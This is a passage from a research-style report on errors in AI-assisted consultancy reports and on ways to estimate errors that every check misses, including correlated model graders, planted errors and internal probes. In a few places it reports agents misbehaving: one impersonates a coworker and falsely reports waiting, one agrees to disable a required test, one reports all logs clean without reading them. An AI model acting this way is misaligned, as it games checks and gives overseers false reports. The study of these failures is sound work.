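Even the count of 16 depends on judgment. GPTZero labelled one citation hallucinated because its link to the news site BleepingComputer led to a missing page, but acknowledged that the site might have removed the article. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* says the accounting news site planned to do its own check of the EY report, but EY had taken the report down by then.

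Other errors don't depend on how GPTZero defines a hallucination. EY's report gave $200 billion as the value of all loyalty points in the world and, a few pages later, as the value of unredeemed points alone. It cited a McKinsey study for the second figure. GPTZero found no such study, but it found the same citation, word for word, in a blog post published six months before EY's report. EY or its AI tool may have taken the false citation from that post.

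Withdrawing a report leaves its copies in circulation. A Canberra Times article that mentioned EY's report had run in more than 60 Australian newspapers. GPTZero also got ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity to repeat the report's claims. If another company's assistant retrieved the report, that company's grounding check would pass these claims.

### KPMG and PwC

In June 2026 GPTZero examined an October 2025 KPMG report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. It found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 resembled a real source but had altered titles or other false details, and the remaining 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero was confident enough to call 16 of the 28 hallucinated.

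A wrong citation and a false claim are different errors, and GPTZero's line-by-line verdicts make it possible to compare them:

| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Citations | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hallucinated | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Unsure | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Impossible to trace | 12 | not assessed | not assessed | not assessed |

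Six of the 16 "hallucinated" citations led to a source that supported KPMG's claim. For example, KPMG gave the wrong title and date for a Škoda press release about adding ChatGPT to its voice assistant, but Škoda did add it. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim. The numbers are small and GPTZero didn't verify every claim, but anyone who checked only whether the sources existed would have missed some of the worst errors.

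In one of those errors, KPMG cited a real article about the bank UBS's AI platform, but the article doesn't describe the agents that KPMG claimed UBS was using. UBS told the Financial Times that the claim was "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways also rejected KPMG's claims about it, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. All the organisations named in the disputed case studies objected to them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. Their denials are better evidence than GPTZero's labels, because the organisations know what software they use.

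KPMG withdrew the report after learning of the false claims, but trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had already cited it, according to Futurism. The organisations could have spotted the errors at any time in those eight months, but only if they had known that the report mentioned them.

In July, GPTZero published its findings on four reports by PwC Middle East. It identified only four citations that met its definition of a hallucination. One was to a study of air quality in Riyadh that does not appear in the journal PwC named. International Accounting Bulletin reports that the Financial Times verified GPTZero's research.

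False claims were the bigger problem. One report said public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia used Citizen Pulse, a PwC system for analysing feedback from citizens. GPTZero found no evidence of this in the cited pages or elsewhere, though PwC's Australian firm had run surveys under the same name. Another report said China had 13 million public charging points for electric vehicles, but the source it cited put the number at 3.58 million.

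PwC kept the reports and said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* (2026). The charging-point figure is wrong, so new citations can't correct it.

GPTZero advertises its citation checker in these articles, so it benefits from finding many errors and from defining them broadly. It acknowledges that the tool often flags sound citations, which is why a person checks the results. The articles don't include how many reports the software scanned, so readers can't tell from them how common such errors are in consultants' work.

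### Accenture disputes the cause

The most recent case, from November 2026, shows how hard it can be to establish that a model caused an error. GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to Accenture. Fifteen were in a 2025 paper on farming policy that the firm's African arm produced with IE University, and 16 were in two research papers by Accenture staff. A headline in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) refers to as many as 15 "fictitious citations and case studies".

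Despite its headline, Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) points out that GPTZero's definition of a fake citation includes real publications cited with a wrong title, date or author. Citation software and careless typing can also produce these mistakes, so the errors alone don't show that a model caused them.

The farming paper also contained substantive errors. It reported that AI had improved the detection of a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1% accuracy, but according to GPTZero, the cited study was about Africa. Accenture told the Financial Times that it had found human error and no evidence of AI hallucinations, but it declined to explain how it had reached that conclusion. Such an error could mislead readers whatever its cause, but a firm that misidentifies the cause may fix the wrong part of its process.

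### Rules that did not stop the errors

Several of these firms had rules that should have caught the errors. Deloitte tells clients that people must always review AI output. PwC says it expects all staff to follow its quality-control processes. KPMG's rules require human oversight and source checks, according to The Executive Brief's *Only 5 of KPMG’s 45 citations check out, GPTZero says*. All three firms could truthfully have said in a survey that they use human review.

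In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy court for a filing that cited incorrect cases and misquoted the bankruptcy code. According to the blog DevelopmentCorporate, the firm acknowledged that the filing contained hallucinations and that its staff had not followed its internal AI policies. Computing and National Technology News both mention the apology but don't report who noticed the errors, so the case is not in the table above.

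None of the firms has published a record of who checked which source, so it is impossible to tell whether reviewers skipped the check, as Sullivan & Cromwell's explanation suggests, or did it badly. A firm can prevent skipped checks by refusing to publish until someone has signed off on every source, but preventing bad checks requires better reviewers or a better method.

Checking the citations would have taken little time, given that the firms hoped the reports would win them clients. At two minutes each, opening all 27 of EY's references would have taken less than an hour. Comparing a source with the claim it is cited for takes longer, perhaps ten minutes, so KPMG's 45 citations would have taken about seven and a half hours.

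### What the Air Canada ruling changes

Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812 in total. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind the courts, although Datbot describes it as a precedent. It still gives other customers a clear argument to use.

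A company therefore can't assume that it will escape responsibility by blaming the software. It also has a reason to keep records of its tests and reviews, since it may have to show that it took reasonable care. It is still unclear how much checking would count as reasonable, because Air Canada offered little evidence that it had done any.

The payout alone gives companies little reason to check answers. The support assistant in the earlier examples gives 200 wrong answers a day, and an automatic check catches 160 of them. Staff need almost 22 hours a day to read everything the check flags, which costs about $650 at $30 an hour. If one wrong answer in 1,000 led to a payout of $812, catching 160 errors would save about $130 a day. Avoided payouts would cover the cost of the review only if the rate were at least one in 200. Most customers with a small loss will never go to a tribunal, so lost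 customers and bad publicity probably give companies a stronger reason to check.

Consultancies face a different risk from errors because clients pay for the document itself and may want a refund. Deloitte's refund was about 120 times what Air Canada had to pay, not counting the damage to Deloitte's reputation. But EY had no client for its loyalty report, so it had no fee to refund. Its main risk was embarrassment, and that risk was small until GPTZero began scanning consultants' reports.

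### What incident databases count

Incident databases collect such cases, mainly from news reports. According to Globaia, the OECD's monitor has more than 14,000 entries and the AI Incident Database has more than 5,000. The AI Incident Database total probably counts articles rather than separate events, because Newser's article about Cursor is report 5167 there, while the KPMG case, from more than a year later, is only *Incident 1563*.

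The summaries in the OECD's monitor are AI-generated and can be less precise than the articles they summarize. The OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* describes KPMG's citations and case studies as mostly fabricated or misattributed, but GPTZero, which checked the citations, reached no firm verdict on 24 of the 45. Researchers who use the monitor to study what causes AI errors would need to read the original reports.

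Widely used products also appear more often in incident databases. The technology site CIOL makes this point about ChatGPT, which has so many users that journalists and researchers watch it closely. A little-known insurance chatbot could have a much higher error rate and never appear in one.

### ChatSee's 10,000 failures

Invented facts seem to be a minor problem in a much larger collection of failures. ChatSee, a business AI vendor, analysed more than 10,000 failures that it says occurred between 2023 and 2026. Ellison reports that less than 10% of them were hallucinations. Failures to resolve a customer's problem or pass it to a person were the largest group, at 31.1%. Failed actions, such as calling the wrong tool, had risen by 62% since the second quarter of 2024.

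These figures may fairly describe the failures ChatSee collected, but they depend heavily on where it looked, and Ellison's article doesn't break the failures down by source. Failed handovers would be common in a sample drawn mostly from customer-service conversations, whereas consultants' reports and legal filings involve no handovers, and their failures would mostly be invented sources. A change in the mix could also produce the 62% rise, for example if ChatSee collected more failures from agents in 2026 than in 2024. As a vendor, ChatSee also has a commercial interest in which failures companies worry about.

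The categories overlap. When Cursor's assistant invented a login policy, it stated something false and failed to solve the customers' problem, so one analyst might record the incident as a hallucination and another as a failed resolution.

Hallucinations are also easier to miss than failed handovers, because customers don't report answers they believe. Suppose an assistant hallucinates 100 times and fails to hand over a customer 30 times. If people notice a tenth of the hallucinations and all the failed handovers, the company will record 10 hallucinations and 30 failed handovers. Hallucinations will be 25% of the recorded failures but 77% of the real ones. Ellison's advice to "stop obsessing over hallucinations" therefore doesn't follow from ChatSee's numbers, though they are a good reason to test handovers too.

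### Why public cases can't show who finds most errors

The ten incidents at the start of this section have the same problem. Suppose companies make 1,000 serious errors and find 950 of them internally, while outsiders find the other 50. If the press reports 10 of those 50 and the companies announce one of their 950, the public record will contain 11 cases. Outsiders will have found 10 of them, or 91%, even though they found only 5% of all the errors.

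None of the ten companies found its own error and then announced it. The closest case is the further correction to Deloitte's Australian report in February 2026, which the department disclosed on its website without saying who had found the mistakes. One would expect this even if internal checks work very well. If a reviewer at a consultancy deletes an invented reference before publication, there is nothing to announce, and if she finds it a week later, the firm can quietly replace the file.

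Publicly known cases seem to be a small fraction of the AI systems that companies withdraw, if a survey by Sinch, which sells messaging services to businesses, is even roughly right. CXM's *Most Enterprises Have Had to Pull a Live AI Agent Offline* reports that, of the surveyed organisations that had launched an agent for customers, 74% had since rolled it back or shut it down. The most common reason was exposure of personal data, followed by hallucinations and risks to the brand. Sinch has a commercial interest in the subject, and a rollback may follow a customer's complaint as easily as an internal check.

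Publicly known incidents are also unrepresentative of model errors in general. Anyone can check a citation in a public report online, and a mistake by a famous firm attracts press coverage. But outsiders can't check a patient's notes for an invented examination or an internal memo for a wrong figure. Public cases therefore include many false citations and few errors in private documents. Even users who see the output often give no sign of an error. *Invisible Failures in Human–AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found this for 78% of the failures it identified in a large set of chatbot conversations.

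The times in the table are probably too short for the same reason. The table can't include a report whose invented sources will be exposed in 2028, or one that nobody will ever check.

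## Which errors pass every check, and can their number be estimated?

An error is most likely to pass every check when all the checks have the same weakness and nobody who later sees the result can tell it is wrong. Omissions often meet both conditions. A company can estimate how many errors it is missing, but the estimate will usually be too low. No business or hospital seems to have published such an estimate for a language model it uses.

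### Why two checks catch less than expected

Suppose a reviewer who misses 40% of errors and a grader that misses 20% both check every answer the support assistant gives. If their misses are independent, the reviewer misses 40% of the errors the grader missed, so 8% of all errors (0.4 × 0.2) get past both. But if the reviewer misses everything the grader misses, 20% get past both, and the reviewer adds no protection.

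Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the cases in between:

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and r is the correlation between the misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent, and it rises as the checks miss more of the same errors. The assistant makes 200 errors a day, so the formula gives:

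| Correlation between misses | Share missed by both | Errors a day missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 16 |
| 0.3 | 14% | 28 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 40 |

Even a blatant error can get past two people in a row. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, describes a filing that cited nonexistent court cases and reports that the trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later threw out. Either the lawyer or the court could have looked the cases up, but perhaps the court assumed that the lawyer had.

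### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models in that test was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

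A panel of graders has the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors were so similar that the panel gave about as much information as two independent graders. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Many of the items were ambiguous, and the "right" answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But even on the items that people found easy, the panel gave less information than three independent graders would have.

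A company can't work out how often all the models in a large panel fail together just by comparing them in pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in a test failed on the same 5.2% of maths problems, although the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%. The finding rests on just 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Choosing a grader from another company may help only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models on false claims, using the models' internal activity to determine which claims they accepted. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But both models in different-family pairs still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, only slightly less than the 9.8% for same-family pairs. When the activity was read a second way, same-family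 pairs did slightly better. A second grader's accuracy therefore matters as well as who made it.

Many models share a weakness at detecting omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had a range of AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. If the 11 systems in Litvak's main comparison had the same catch rates but missed errors independently, all 11 would have missed only about 1 error in 6,500.

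### Why a person can add more than a second model

People make different mistakes from models, so a person can be a useful second check even if she is less accurate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between two models from different companies. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake images in legal evidence, found correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people's results and models' results, and 0.66 to 0.84 between the results of different models.

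A medical study found a similar result. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) asked five models, all now old, to list five possible diagnoses for each of 2,133 written cases. Although most of the models were more accurate than the average physician, an individual physician included the correct diagnosis 30% to 38% of the time when a model left it out. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers and AI systems also commented on largely different paragraphs of research papers, though that doesn't show that the comments were right.

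This advantage shrinks when people see the model's answer first. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people working alone were right on 36.7% of the questions that the model Claude Sonnet got wrong, but on only 20.6% when they saw Sonnet's suggestions. Shi and colleagues did not treat this comparison as a controlled experiment, but the result fits the evidence on automation bias.

People's answers can also influence a model's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial in which a model's diagnoses included all of a clinician's in 48% of cases when the model answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. A company that wants two independent checks should record both verdicts before either checker sees the other's.

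### When no signal arrives

Errors that pass every check may still come to light if someone notices the consequences, but often nobody can. A customer who asks whether her insurance covers a burst pipe doesn't know the answer, so she can't correct a wrong one. Even people who are looking for errors can overestimate how well they find them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

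The consequence may also come too late to be a useful warning. Suppose an insurer's assistant wrongly tells 20 customers a day that their policy covers flood damage, and the first of them learns the truth eight months later, when the insurer refuses her claim. By then about 4,800 customers have received the wrong answer. Most will never have a flood, so they will never find out. The insurer may also have replaced the model and deleted the early traces.

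In other cases the person harmed never sees the output. If a model summarises a job application and leaves out a required certificate, the manager turns down the applicant, who receives an ordinary rejection letter. The manager can't learn from the result either, because nobody sees how the applicant would have done the job. If the model had invented a certificate instead, the interviewer might well have noticed. The tool would then look too generous in the company's records, even if it more often leaves out real certificates.

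Staff may also use AI tools that the company doesn't log. If an employee uses her personal chatbot account to summarize a contract, the company's systems have no record of it, and any mistake in the summary looks like her own. The company could catch some of these errors by checking finished documents regardless of how staff wrote them.

### How an early mistake spreads through an agent's work

Agents can make an error harder to detect by building on it. Suppose the support assistant misreads an order date of 3 March as 3 May and writes it in its scratchpad. It then uses that date to calculate the return deadline, approve the refund and write to the customer. The message, the refund and the scratchpad all agree, so a grader that compares them will miss the error unless it also checks the date in the order database.

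Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Their analysis of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mentioned earlier, also traced where each error began. In the main set of 88 runs, the first error typically came about 18% of the way through, and another two thirds of the run passed before the failure became visible. Wrong decisions started 42% of the failures, and invented facts or results started 26%. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the wrong information and used it again.

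Noticing a problem didn't solve it. An agent or tool flagged something in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the wrong information. Typically the agents made a new plan based on the same false belief. Wang and colleagues also assessed which controls could have reached each error:

| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
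| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files or databases | 43% |
| A rule for stopping when the agent makes no progress | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

Returning the agents to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or instructions, which the agents would have followed again. All these figures are judgments by the Claude model that read the runs, and nobody re-ran the tasks with the controls in place. The runs were question-answering and programming exercises, so the percentages may not hold for an agent that handles refunds.

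A text search of the original data found that a content filter had stopped the lead agent in 26 of 58 runs by one system. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A company that scores only final answers would wrongly blame the agents' reasoning for these failures.

### Why teams of agents check less

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. Each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases at a low average cost, but no program could do both.

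With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Each coder on a team was assigned part of the program, and nobody was responsible for whether the whole program was safe. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient records, less likely to discover that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they knew. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage.

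Adding reviewers for each part did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to consider safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, let it change any file, and give the team a written safety specification. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was smaller (3 to 17 points), and it was less clear that a lack of checking explained it. All the models came from Anthropic, and another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour, so the results need repeating elsewhere.

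Larger teams can also pressure an agent that is supposed to enforce a rule. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to disable a required software test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more supported the request. When models had to check 16 teammates' logs for misconduct, Google's Argon wrongly reported that all was well in 6% of runs, whereas OpenAI's Astra and Sol read every log in every run. A manager who receives an all-clear should ask which logs the agent opened.

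### Planting known errors

The simplest way to estimate how many errors go unseen is to plant known errors and count how many the checks catch. The support team could put a realistic error in each of 50 correct answers, mix these with the day's ordinary answers, and remove the planted ones before they reach a customer. If the checks catch 35 of the 50, their recall is about 70%. If they also catch 140 real errors that day, the estimated total is 140 / 0.7, or 200, so about 60 got through. With only 50 planted errors, recall could plausibly be from 56% to 81%, which puts the total between about 170 and 250.

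The planted errors have to be as hard to catch as real ones. The models caught nearly all of Litvak's first set, so Litvak made a harder one, partly by deleting text. The team should also test different kinds of error separately. For example, if the checks catch 10% of planted omissions, each real omission they catch represents about ten real omissions in total. Litvak points out that this method doesn't work for errors that no system can catch, because there are no caught errors to multiply.

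A test with planted errors should also run the checks under their usual conditions. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer searched financial drafts for a planted wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line of the accounts, and all of them when it had nine lookups. A company that gives its reviewers extra time during the test will overestimate how many errors they catch in normal work.

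### Re-examining a random sample

A company can also ask experts to re-examine a random sample from scratch, with access to the order records, the current policies and anything else they need. This can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. It is also faster than waiting for consequences, because an expert can immediately check the answer about flood damage against the policy.

Suppose experts find 20 errors in 1,000 answers, and the ordinary checks had flagged 14 of them. If the system gives 10,000 answers a day, the 6 missed errors imply that about 60 a day get through. With so few missed errors in the sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 30 to 130. At five minutes an answer, the experts would need about 83 hours to review the sample.

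The sample must include outputs that the checks rated safe. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by their risk of error. Reviewing the riskiest 20% would have caught an estimated 40% of major errors, leaving 60% among translations that looked safer. A panel of models identified those errors, so the real proportions may differ.

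Experts miss errors too, as the annotators of the dictated medical notes did, so it is worth having two experts work separately. Comparing their lists also helps to estimate how many errors both missed.

### Comparing two checks of the same outputs

Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. For errors, suppose one check finds 40, another finds 60, and 20 are on both lists. The second check found half of the first check's 40 errors. If it also found half of all errors, the total is 120 (40 × 60 / 20):

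| | Second check found it | Second check missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First check found it | 20 | 20 |
| First check missed it | 40 | 40 (estimated) |

Even if the checks are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from roughly 90 to 145.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If there are another 30 omissions that neither check can detect, the estimate is still 120, but the true total is 150. The estimate is also too low when some errors are harder for both checks to catch than others. Suppose there are 160 errors, and the first check finds 40 of them (25%) and the second finds 60 (37.5%). Independent checks would have about 15 errors in common. If both tend to find the easy ones, they might have 20 in common, and the formula would again give 120.

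The formula can also overestimate the total if the checks look for different things. A rule that catches wrong amounts and a reviewer who looks for rude replies will have few errors in common, even if there are few errors in total. Before using the formula, people need to remove false alarms from both lists and confirm that the checks found the same error, not two errors in the same answer. Because models overlap so much, a person and a model will usually make a better pair than two models, provided neither sees the other's findings.

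The two people who labelled 80 conversations with the coffee-ordering agent found 15 and 9 defects, with 8 in common. The formula gives a total of about 17, of which they had found 16. The true total could be higher, because the formula assumes that their misses were independent, and both would miss an error that the conversation doesn't reveal, such as a wrong price in the shop's database.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that two models share some errors without asking an expert for the right answers. They showed each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models do this for the same pair, they share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that two models accepted were false, and the method could prove that at least 11% were. It gives only a minimum because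 it misses errors when a model consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

### The missing measurements

Amoei and colleagues propose that before adopting a model, hospitals measure how often it and their clinicians get the same cases wrong. Clinicians and the model would diagnose the same cases separately, and experts would then score both. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong on 9.5%, the model on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.71%, so the model and clinicians would catch fewer of each other's mistakes than their separate error rates suggest. The researchers know of no hospital that has published this breakdown for its own cases.

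The closest hospital evidence comes from a test of a model that checks radiology reports for errors. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, the model Qwen3 found 96% of 335 errors, while three radiologists found 67%, 53% and 45%. Experts had already confirmed all 335 errors, so the comparison can't measure how many errors nobody had found.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report the share of AI-generated research outputs that have defects and how long each defect took to find. These figures would cover only the defects that someone found, unless the companies also used one of the three methods above.

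Cost may be one reason nobody publishes these estimates. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it and the clinicians are wrong together more than 1.2 times as often as independent errors would predict. By their calculation, even a model whose errors were fully independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, because the result would be too uncertain. With 20,000 cases, which experts would have to assess one by one, it would still pass only 60% of the time.

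## How far does practice lag behind research?

Researchers have tested several error-detection methods that few companies report using. Some measure how much a model's answers vary, and others read the numbers a model computes internally. Practice lags behind research, but by less than the published scores suggest, because researchers mostly tested these methods on older models and on data with far more errors than a good product makes.

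Most of the scores are AUROC figures. A detector's AUROC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare.

| Method | Published result | What a company needs | Cost per answer | Reported use in products |
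|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model grader | On clear questions, agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other | The text and written criteria | At least one model call | About half of respondents in two surveys |
| Grounding check | Recall of 35% to 92% | The answer and its source documents | Under half a second for Google's | Sold by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others |
| Semantic entropy | AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that vary, 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated errors | Permission to ask the model again | 5 to 10 times the cost of the answer | One survey grouped repeated questioning with model graders |
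| Detector inside the model | AUROC of 0.85 to 0.91 on long answers | The model's internal activity | Almost nothing | Anthropic runs related monitors |
| Detector inside a second model | AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 | The answer, its sources and an open model | 0.06 to 0.2 seconds | Research code |
| Declining below a confidence threshold | Can cap the average error rate under certain assumptions | A confidence score and labelled answers | Little beyond the score | Nubank hands over low-confidence cases but gives no error rate |

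### Asking the same question several times

When a model has little basis for an answer, it often gives a different one each time. Semantic entropy measures this variation. The system asks the same question perhaps ten times with the randomness switched on. A smaller model then sorts the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "You have 30 days" and "Returns close after 30 days" would count as one answer. If p is the share of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is:

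H = −Σ p ln p

For a question about a shop's returns deadline, ten answers might look like this:

| Answers | Calculation | H |
|---|---|---|
| All ten give 30 days | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| Five give 30 days, three give 14 and two give 60 | −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) | 1.03 |
| Ten different deadlines | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |

The company flags answers whose entropy is above a threshold. A 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues made the method well known. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), that paper showed that the method detects a subset of hallucinations, the arbitrary ones called confabulations.

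An error that the model repeats every time gets a score of 0, so the check treats it as safe. For example, if last year's delivery page is still in the shop's index, all ten answers may wrongly say that return postage is free.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness on trivia and science questions. For each question, they collected one answer with the model's randomness off and 15 with it on, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. It can do worse than guessing (0.5) because correct answers sometimes vary, while self-consistent errors never do.

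Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones. Suppose a small model makes 80 varying errors and 20 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 20 of each. The share of errors that semantic entropy is likely to miss rises from 20% to 50%, even though total errors fall from 100 to 40. The study used models from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for the latest ones.

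More recent tests are also discouraging. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and 0.82 for the best run of a detector that combines it with 30 other signals. The method also works poorly on long answers, which may contain one false date among 20 true statements. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts it to single claims by generating 25 more answers and sorting them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The score measures how much the answers vary, so a claim scores 0 if all 25 support it, all contradict it or all leave it out. A company using this version would therefore also need to count how many answers support the claim.

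A company that rents its model can use semantic entropy without special access, because the method only requires sending the model questions. But if each of the support assistant's 10,000 daily answers costs 1 cent, generating five to ten extra answers per question would add $500 to $1,000 a day to the original $100. For an agent, the company would also have to compare proposed actions without carrying them out, or the agent might issue the same refund ten times.

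### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). These numbers are the model's internal activity. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from them whether the text is wrong. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

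probability of error = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model has to compute h anyway, so the extra calculation takes almost no compute.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. To get labelled examples, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name or date in thousands of answers. Their best probe for the open model Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.90 on long factual answers, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. It did equally well on medical questions of a kind not in its training data.

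At a false-alarm rate of 10%, this probe caught 72% of the invented items in the factual answers. But that rate applies to each name or date, not to each answer, so an answer with ten correct names and dates has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of having at least one wrongly flagged, if false alarms are independent. Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes are not reliable enough for production.

The method also targets only some errors. It does not target an answer that names a real judge and a real case but wrongly says that the judge decided it, because neither name is false. The labels are also imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

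*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that adding a trainable prompt to an ordinary probe improves detection on newer models (the Qwen3 family). The gains are for questions like those in the training data, so it is unclear how well the method would work when customers ask about something new.

### Why renting a model gets in the way

Most companies can't attach a probe to the model they use, because its internal activity stays on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They send the provider text and get text back. Of the 20 deployed systems that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews, 17 used closed models.

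A company can get around this by having an open model read the finished answer. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave such an "observer" the source passages, the question and the answer, and trained a probe on the observer's internal activity. The observer doesn't write anything, so the check takes only 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. Across four observers, the probes' AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89 on answers from six models, two of them closed.

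Asking the same observers directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.73, far below that of the probes. Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one wording of the question, so a better prompt might narrow the gap. Averaging a probe's score with an existing text-based detector's score raised the AUROC to 0.92.

These results come from data in which 35% of answers had unsupported content. On the two closed models' answers, where the share was about 10%, the best observer's F1 fell to about 0.40. An F1 of 0.40 could mean that the probe catches 70% of errors but only 28% of its flags are right. For the support assistant, which is wrong 2% of the time, only about 1 flag in 15 would be right at the same recall and false-alarm rate.

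An observer may also lack the knowledge to judge a better model's answers. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes worked almost as well on other models' answers as on their own model's, but less well when those other models were larger. They suggest that the smaller model may not have learned the facts. This should matter less if the observer has the source passages in its prompt and can compare the answer with them.

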